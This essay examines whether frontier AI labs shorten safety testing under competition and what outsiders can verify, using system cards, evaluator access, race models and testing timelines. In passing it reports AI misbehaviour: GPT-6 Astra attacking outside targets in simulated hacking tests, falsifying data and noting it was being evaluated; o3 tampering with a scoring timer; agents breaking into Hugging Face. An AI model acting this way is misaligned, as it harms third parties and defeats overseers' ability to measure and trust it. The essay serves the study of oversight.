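# Do frontier AI labs put release speed ahead of safety, and can outsiders check?

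## How frontier models are released, tested and checked from outside

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are called frontier labs. Before a release, a lab usually tests whether the new model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it deceives its users, and how easily users can persuade it to ignore its safety training. The lab then decides whether to release the model, and normally publishes a report on the tests, called a system card or model card.

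Critics say that competition makes labs release models before safety work is done. The labs reply that they test models well even when they move fast, and hold them back when they must. The questions are whether competition does have this effect and whether anyone outside the companies can tell.

Whether labs put release speed ahead of safety is hard to judge without knowing what happens inside them. To show that a lab cut its testing short, outsiders need to know what it planned to test, what it did test, what the tests found and who objected. Most of this information is in internal documents or known only to staff. If outsiders find no sign of a shortcut, the lab may have been careful, or it may have disclosed too little for them to tell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the labs, reports that most outside evaluators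 get the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few get earlier or deeper access.

### One model's route to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and has published enough about it to follow the usual steps.

Training comes first. The model learns from a large body of data, then practises tasks and is rewarded for good attempts (reinforcement learning). The company chooses the data and decides when to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only a few sentences on this, saying that the datasets were diverse and that the company filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI's passage about two earlier models was slightly fuller, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that grades AI companies on disclosure, found it unclear on how OpenAI had acquired its data.

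The lab then deploys the model internally, for its own staff to use. OpenAI's written safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Because Astra was so good at hacking, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. Astra had to pass alignment tests (checks that a model stays within what its developers and users want) before staff could use it, and a period of restricted use followed. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of Astra and monitored all its tool-using work with a system that alerts people who can stop it. The company set these conditions, judged whether it had met them, and is the public's only source on them. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors typically cannot see the systems a lab runs internally.

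Most testing also happens in-house. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, explains how the company judged Astra's hacking ability. A model reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a high-level goal alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of that material in training, the team built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working through it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that the model was at the Critical level.

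The team also tested what Astra would do with this skill. In one test, they gave it extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

Third-party evaluators, the organisations outside a lab that test its models, get access late and only by invitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra tried to attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500.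 These exercises revealed behaviour that OpenAI's own test with a planted target had not. AISI cautioned that Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be a simulation, and that it could not yet say how much this affected the result.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra. For two of those days, it had fast access to a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but at the two highest effort settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo judged that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

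OpenAI itself made the decision to release Astra. It had set the threshold, found that Astra crossed it, and then judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Such decisions usually come with limits on who can use the model for what. OpenAI gave most users a restricted version of Astra and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced hacking work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are one model with identical weights. Fable, which is available to everyone, blocks certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is for vetted users, blocks fewer. Anthropic also says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, but the public cannot see how much they count in a given case.

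On launch day OpenAI published the system card and a one-page digest, *Safety overview* (2026). In the digest OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but AISI's simulated attacks and Apollo's three days appear only in the full card. Six days after release OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, warning that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, and removed a chart it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. OpenAI deserves credit for logging these changes, though customers had been using the model for days or weeks by then.

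### Open and closed models

Astra is a closed model. OpenAI keeps its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, private, and other people can only send it queries. Some developers publish the weights of some models. Anyone can then copy, run and retrain those models, and examine them as deeply and for as long as they like.

Outsiders can download an open-weight model, but the weights contain no record of which tests the developer ran, how long it spent on them or whether a tester objected. With OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, the main worry was that criminals would retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI retrained it for those purposes itself to estimate the worst case. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the procedure after their comments. This is public because OpenAI described the process, and its reasons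 for rejecting some recommendations, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and in the documents released with the model.

Developers that release open weights do not necessarily make a habit of outside testing, either. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in their dealings with outside assessors, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside pre-release tests of Chinese systems.

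### Black-box and white-box access

The lab behind a closed model decides how much access testers get. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, or that a particular trick defeats its safeguards, but it is much harder to show that a model cannot do something. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen may lack the knowledge, may have learned to refuse, or may have been blocked by a separate filter, and these can look the same from outside. The lab can help by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, or by switching the filters off. Results also depend on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that no amount of sampling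 can efficiently cover everything a user might type.

Testers with little time can miss rare behaviour. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). If each run carries that chance independently, a tester with time for only 100 runs would have about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification ((1 − 0.0017)^100).

White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights and internal computations. They can retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, look for internal patterns associated with lying, or interfere with the computation midway and watch what changes. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning the model misses entirely, and researchers have begun to measure the difference in experiments. White-box access also creates a security risk because testers can reconstruct or steal more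 of the model, although labs can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work on them remotely.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It includes, for instance, seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. So testers said to have had "only black-box access" may or may not have seen the raw chain of thought.

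Even with complete access to a model's weights, testers can't learn from them what happened inside the company. For example, a tester could examine every weight in Astra and still not know whether a manager had overruled the safety team.

### Four things outsiders may lack

Developers decide whether outsiders get access to their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together on earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, says its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate".

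Outside testers need to know what the lab has already found. At a minimum, the lab can give them a yes-or-no assurance. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI telling the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At most, the lab can share full internal reports and transcripts. Only with these can outsiders check whether a danger score is low because the model is harmless or because the test is weak.

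The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which draws on the AI Security Institute's first year of work, gives one to two weeks for a light, automated round including checks and reporting, another one to two weeks for standard tests with manual work, and several weeks for the deepest tests. Apollo had three days with Astra, less than the light round takes. If testing runs longer, though, the lab may keep changing the model, and the version tested may differ from the one it releases.

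**The right to publish.** Testers who work with OpenAI before a release sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Contract extracts published by OpenAI class the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never makes payment depend on results. METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But when a tester publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether there was nothing to report. Brundage and colleagues also point to a less direct pressure, which is that evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

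### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that a lab had traded safety for speed would be that it released a model after someone inside warned that the tests were unfinished or the results worrying. This is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to find, because they need a document or a witness.

Shortened tests are easier to detect, because testers and system cards often state how many days testing lasted. But a short testing period alone does little to prove that a lab put speed ahead of safety. AISI writes its tests in advance so that it can run them as soon as a model arrives, and a small update needs less scrutiny than a large jump in ability. Stronger evidence would be that the lab or its testers skipped work they themselves thought necessary.

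Weakened rules are easier to spot when labs publish their safety frameworks, because anyone can compare two versions. Labs sometimes drop a rule because experience has shown it to be useless, but a change is suspicious when it allows a model that the old rules would have stopped.

A withheld report reveals the least about testing, because the lab may have run every test and published none of the results. It does show that the lab was willing to launch without giving outsiders anything to check, and some laws now prohibit that even if the lab did the testing.

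Delays, withheld models and added tests are evidence against the claim that labs put speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a hacking test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, held certain larger runs back for longer, and put off parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. A lab that does this loses time to its competitors. A delay is stronger evidence when the lab names the defect and fixes it before release, and weaker when the model was already running late or a public embarrassment had left the lab little choice. Labs also announce their delays but not the tests they skip, so their publications tend to make them look more cautious than they are.

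Proof that a lab took a shortcut doesn't show why it did. The lab may have hurried because a rival had just launched a model, because of a funding round, or because its staff were sure their own model was fine. Blaming competition requires some evidence that the lab chose its release date in response to a rival's move, or for fear of one.

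## Why competition might shorten safety work, and why it might not

Competition might lead AI labs to cut safety tests even if none of them is reckless and all would prefer an industry in which every lab tests thoroughly. A lab that spends an extra month on tests while its rival launches may lose customers, investors and staff. Each lab therefore has a reason to cut some tests, and a stronger one if it expects the others to cut theirs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on US competition law, calls this danger "a race to the bottom on safety".

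### The race as a game

A small game with invented payoffs makes this reasoning easier to check. Two labs, A and B, each choose between testing fully and rushing. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A rushes** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If lab B tests fully, lab A earns 10 by doing the same and 14 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 4 by testing fully and 7 by rushing. A therefore earns more by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to test fully doesn't solve it, because each lab can still earn 14 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

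If outsiders discover a rushed release with probability q, and discovery lowers the lab's payoff by C through fines, lost customers or departing staff, then rushing carries an expected penalty of q × C. With C = 10, the payoffs from rushing change as follows.

| q | Expected penalty | Rushing against a careful rival (testing fully earns 10) | Rushing against a rushing rival (testing fully earns 4) | Result |
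|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 12 | 5 | Both rush |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | One rushes, one tests fully |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 2 | Both test fully |

At q = 0.2, a lab still does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both labs end up with 5, so the weak check lowers their payoffs without making them more careful. At q = 0.5, a lab does better by testing fully, whatever its rival does. At q = 0.35, a lab does slightly better by doing the opposite of its rival, so in the stable outcome one lab rushes and the other tests fully. The game doesn't determine which lab does which.

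Secrecy can lead labs to rush because when testing happens out of sight, q is low, and a lab can expect to get away with skipping some of it. But raising q is not enough if nobody acts on what outsiders find. If C were 2, both labs would rush even if outsiders caught every shortcut.

Outsiders' accusations also have to be accurate. Suppose outsiders catch half of the labs that rush but wrongly accuse three in ten of those that test fully. With C = 10, a lab loses 5 on average if it rushes and 3 if it tests fully. The difference of 2 is too small to deter them, so both labs go back to rushing. A system card with too little detail to show whether a lab tested fully therefore weakens the incentive to do so, even when critics are quick to complain.

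Real labs also compete repeatedly. Suppose each lab tests fully until it sees the other rush, then rushes in every later round. A lab that takes a shortcut gains 4 now (14 instead of 10) but loses 3 in every later round (7 instead of 10). Testing fully is the better choice if the lab values each round at least 4/7 as much as the one before it. This gives labs a reason for restraint even without a regulator, but again only if they can see each other's shortcuts. It also fails if the labs think the race has a last round, after which the winner no longer needs to worry about anyone's response.

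### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race that ends when one of several teams builds the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

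The easiest case to work through is the one in which nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

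With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams it is 70%. More surprisingly, the two-team risk also rises when the teams know more. The model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if each team knows its own skill, and about 52% if each knows both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader only 0.2 ahead in skill lowers its safety level to 0.2.

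The effect depends on how hostile the teams are. At half the enmity (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to zero when no team knows any team's skill, to 33% when each knows only its own, and to 30% when each knows every team's. Complete ignorance is still safest, but sharing information is now slightly safer than keeping it private. Armstrong and colleagues also caution that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

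In this model the teams learn about each other's capability but not each other's precautions, so the result isn't a case against publishing safety tests. A lab has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival's model is nearly as good as its own, and a reason not to if it knows outsiders would notice a skipped test, which is what a higher q means in the two-lab game. In practice the same document often contains both kinds of information. Competitors could learn from OpenAI's publications on Astra how well the model could hack, and anyone could learn that Apollo had three days to test it. A lab could give an auditor the full results and still withhold from its rivals whatever would help them judge how far behind they are.

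### What a week of delay costs

The game assumes that rushing brings an advantage but doesn't explain why. Dean Ball, a co-author of the White House's AI Action Plan, gave a commercial reason in a June 2026 post that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Ball argued that labs spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and earn back a significant part in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay, he argued, cuts into that time.

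If a model earned its money evenly over four months, for example, a one-week delay would cost the lab about 6% of that money. But the lab loses that week only if the window closes on a fixed date, and it usually closes when a rival releases its next model. If every lab waited a week longer, the window would move and each would lose far less. Ball's argument is therefore about what a lab loses by waiting when its rivals don't, which is also what drives the two labs in the game to rush.

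Ball was objecting to delays imposed by the government. The White House had just asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 to allow for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A week's delay sets a lab back equally whether officials or its own safety team ask for it, so his argument also applies to voluntary testing. But Ball gave no figures in the quoted passage, and he was not a neutral observer, since OpenAI had announced his hiring in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) eight days before Willison quoted him.

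Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also disliked the government's approach but thought a short delay would do much less harm. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he wrote that the first few weeks of delay are mostly "free" because other preparations take that long anyway, that many releases feel rushed, and that delays of months would start to hurt. If he is right, a lab that cuts its testing from three weeks to one saves less money than Ball's argument suggests, so it has a weaker justification for the cut.

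### What the labs' own staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures within about a day and, according to Willison, 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

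The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI research. They asked for this because, they said, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they did not ask any company to slow down now. They also did not ask for longer testing before releases or for outside audits, although one signatory from OpenAI, Jason Wolfe, separately called for more openness about training and internal deployment as a place to start.

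The word "pacing" was deliberate. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft because it left out how likely experts think a catastrophe is.

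The statement is good evidence that people inside the labs feel the pressure the race argument describes. It doesn't show whether anyone skipped a test because of that pressure, and it is more about the speed of AI research than the weeks before a launch. Support was also uneven. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit, about 4% of their combined workforce as listed on LinkedIn. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

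The claim that nobody can slow down alone is also convenient for a lab, since it lets the lab express alarm and carry on at full speed. But the signatories were asking for mechanisms that could one day restrain their own employers. Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed. That is consistent with his argument about what a lab loses by slowing down, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would not give a rival the window.

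Antitrust law may be another obstacle. Competing companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and Felstead argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint safety testing even when the testing would clearly do good. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

### Why a lab might test properly anyway

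Customers can punish a lab for an unsafe product. A business that loses data because of an unsafe AI agent can switch to another lab, and other businesses will hear about it. In the two-lab game, suppose enough buyers leave a lone rusher to move 5 points from it to its careful rival, so that each gets 9. Each lab then does better by testing fully, whether the other tests (10 against 9) or rushes (9 against 7), and no inspector is needed. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that putting more resources into safety would increase a lab's sales, and that all the labs are badly underinvesting in it.

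If he is right both that safety work pays for itself and that labs still do too little of it, the market is not correcting them, at least not quickly. The market also gives labs a good reason to test for reliability but a much weaker one to test for catastrophic misuse. Customers will find out if a model invents figures or deletes files, but they are unlikely to learn that it would have helped a stranger make a pathogen. If it did help, most of the victims would not be the lab's customers.

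### Learning from gradual release

A lab can also argue that release is part of testing, since testers cannot try everything users will. On this view, a lab should release a model early to a few users, watch what happens, fix the problems and then widen access. OpenAI has long called this iterative deployment.

There is strong evidence that laboratory tests miss problems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did, give an example from medicine. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Another month of the same validation would probably not have revealed these failures.

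Gradual release does not by itself justify less testing before the first users arrive. It works best for failures that are frequent, visible and reversible. A lab can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Gradual release would also be a poor way to find out whether a model can help cause an epidemic, and it does not protect anyone from a model that does harm before release. In the Hugging Face breach, one of the two models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

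Labs can also disagree about how gradually to release a model. In April 2026, the UK's AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI offered a version to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses, while Anthropic kept Mythos from general release. Both companies could describe their choice as cautious, so a lab's label for its release plan is less informative than who gets access at each stage and what has to happen before the next one.

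### Less careful rivals and China

A lab that cares about safety may still decide not to slow down. It may reason that if it waits, a less careful competitor will lead the field, set the industry's habits and attract the best researchers, so it may do more good by staying in front. Some labs may be right about this. But each lab can easily believe that it is the careful one, and if they all believe it, they all have the same reason to hurry.

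The same argument applies to countries. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States on AI. He was describing the stakes and did not discuss whether one lab should test for longer, but stakes that high would justify many shortcuts. His remark comes close to full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster and take the greatest risks.

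How much a delay would help China depends on the size of the American lead and on what is delayed. In June 2026, Mowshowitz put the lead at roughly nine months, so two months spent on cautious releases would leave seven. According to Transformer, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, in which case a delay of two months would use up at least a third of the lead. Both calculations, however, concern publicly available models. A lab that tests a finished model for another three weeks loses some revenue, which might have paid for later training, but it can continue its research and train the next model in the meantime. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against halting development than against finishing the tests.

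Bessent's own government does not treat safety testing as surrender either. A week after his warning, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to tell each other about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither side committed to slower development.

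### Whether pre-release tests matter most

All of these arguments assume that testing before release greatly affects how much harm a model does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want many defences against AI's risks, not just alignment, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

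This implies that release decisions should depend heavily on who will use a model, for what, and how well prepared everyone else is. A hospital that checks a mediocre model's advice is safer than a careless hospital with a well-tested model. An extra week of tests may therefore prevent less harm than a week spent helping companies patch their software. This argument is weakest for models that act on their own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had misused them, and the failure was in the lab's own test environment. Resilience still helped, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI had linked the break-in to its tests.

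### What each view predicts

If the race argument is right, we should expect labs to shorten testing when a rival is close behind, to set release dates in response to rivals' launches, and to cut the tests that outsiders cannot see before cutting others. We should also expect labs to be more careful when cutting corners is more likely to be detected or would do them more harm if it were, for example when a law requires them to publish or a scandal has drawn public attention. Ball's argument also implies that labs will be more willing to spend time on safety before a model is ready to sell than after, when each week of delay loses them revenue.

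If pressure from customers makes labs take safety seriously, a lab with a poor safety record should lose business and improve, and labs should test most thoroughly for the faults that paying users notice. A lab that believes in gradual release should start with few users, publish what it learns from them, and sometimes narrow access again. A lab that releases a new model to everyone on the first day, with no report, is not following that approach, even if it claims to be.

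The record already casts some doubt on the view that labs will slow down only if their rivals do too or a government makes them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training after their models took unauthorised actions in hacking tests, although both were also reportedly working on more powerful models. Anthropic has since delayed another training run. Labs in a race can pause like this, but a lab in a strict prisoner's dilemma would do so only if something had changed its payoffs.

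Kapoor and colleagues' view is the least useful for predicting when a lab will release a model. On their view, the length of a lab's tests will be a poor guide to the harm that follows, which will depend more on how people use the model and how well society has prepared. Someone who accepts this could still want to know whether a lab had done the tests it promised.

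## OpenAI's shrinking testing windows, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the company's testing, as Swan writes in *Safety Versus Profits*. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had less than a week. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. If they were right, competition led OpenAI to cut testing time, as the race argument predicts.

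Both figures come from anonymous sources. Companies and testers have published others on the record, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects many of them. The table combines both kinds of evidence and includes rival labs.

| Release | Model | Testing time | Who tested | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About six months | Not specified | Anonymous report |
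| February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | "A number of weeks" | Outside groups | Company statement |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | One week | OpenAI's own staff | Anonymous report, which an unnamed OpenAI representative confirmed |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | One week | METR | Tester's statement |
| April 2025 | o3 | Less than a week | Some testers | Anonymous report |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Three weeks, or 15 days | METR | Tester's statement (weeks), company statement (days) |
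| 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | About a week | Outside testers | Paper by Charnock and colleagues |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Apollo | Company statement |

The drop from six months to less than a week is uncertain, because the GPT-4 figure seems to describe the whole testing effort and the o3 figure only the testers who had the least time. METR got a copy of GPT-4.5 a week before its release, but by its own count it had three weeks with o3 two months later. (OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days, which is three weeks if these were working days.) METR still thought three weeks was short, and warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal further abilities or risks.

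METR's access to GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the longest that miclchen found for any recent model. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's head, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual and deserved credit for sharing sensitive information. So METR's time with OpenAI's models grew during 2025, while the company's critics were quoting the Financial Times. A year later, Apollo had three days with Astra, far fewer than METR had with GPT-5, but Apollo runs different tests, and a fair comparison would need its times for earlier models.

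Testers have run short of time at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. When Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided to give no formal assessment. This is more informative than a count of days because the tester itself judged that it could not reach a conclusion. miclchen also cites AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, which says that testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days, the same figure as in the EU's code of practice. Every period in the table is shorter than that, except GPT-4's six months and perhaps Gemini's "number of weeks".

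### GPT-4o's single week

The most detailed account of a compressed test is a July 2024 Washington Post report on GPT-4o, reprinted in the Sun Journal. GPT-4o was the first big launch under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

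An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed much of this. He said one week had been enough to complete the tests but called the timing "squeezed". His team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model arrived. In April he had also agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

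Under this plan, a bad result could change what OpenAI released without moving the date. But the plan depended on a week of testing being enough to find a bad result, and on somebody having time to study it. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative said his team came away thinking "Let's not do it again." Nobody quoted in the report alleged the tests had found GPT-4o to be dangerous, and staff had expected it to pass. The complaint was that the tests had to fit in before a launch date that was already set, and the company's representative and its critics largely agree about that. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February,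 described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet a shipping date. None of them said a rival's plans had determined the date.

### Earlier versions and automated tests

Some outside testers also worked on a slightly different model from the one the public got. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a tester who starts weeks before a launch often gets one. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that this was bad practice. According to Swan, OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models. In the o3 system card, OpenAI says that outside assessors received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, but that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints.

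A lab gives testers an early copy of a model so that testing can happen while training continues. To have the final model tested, the lab must stop changing it, and every further day of testing then delays the launch. Results from an early copy may not apply to the released model, but the lab can reduce that risk by repeating the most important tests on the final version.

The difference between an early checkpoint and the released model matters more for some tests than for others. A few more weeks of training are unlikely to add much to a model's knowledge of biology, so testing an early checkpoint should give a fair idea of that knowledge. The model's manner, honesty and how readily it refuses requests can change faster, because developers shape them late in training. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update that changed GPT-4o's manner within days.

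The Financial Times also criticised OpenAI over a kind of test it had promised to run. Testers can retrain a model on specialised material to estimate how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. This takes custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, and its safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. If that is right, OpenAI left out a test it had committed to, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a short testing period. The company replied that no standard requires such retraining and that it documents its methods openly. It later retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss in this way. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

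OpenAI defended its shorter testing times mainly by saying that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. An automated program can put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers overnight, which human testers could not do in weeks.

Automated testing helps less when someone has to check whether a score is right. On one of METR's tasks, o3 had to make a program run faster on a specialised chip. In 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that the program seemed to finish almost at once. An automated test that relied on the timer would have rated such a run as excellent.

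In METR's report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, checking for faulty tasks raised the estimate of the model's "time horizon" by 28%. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR's first estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. Staff then read many of an earlier checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks. Without these, the estimate was 3 hours 28 minutes. METR still concluded that the model posed a low risk, but an error of that size could matter for a model close to a danger threshold, and a tester with three days might not find it.

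### The update that flattered its users

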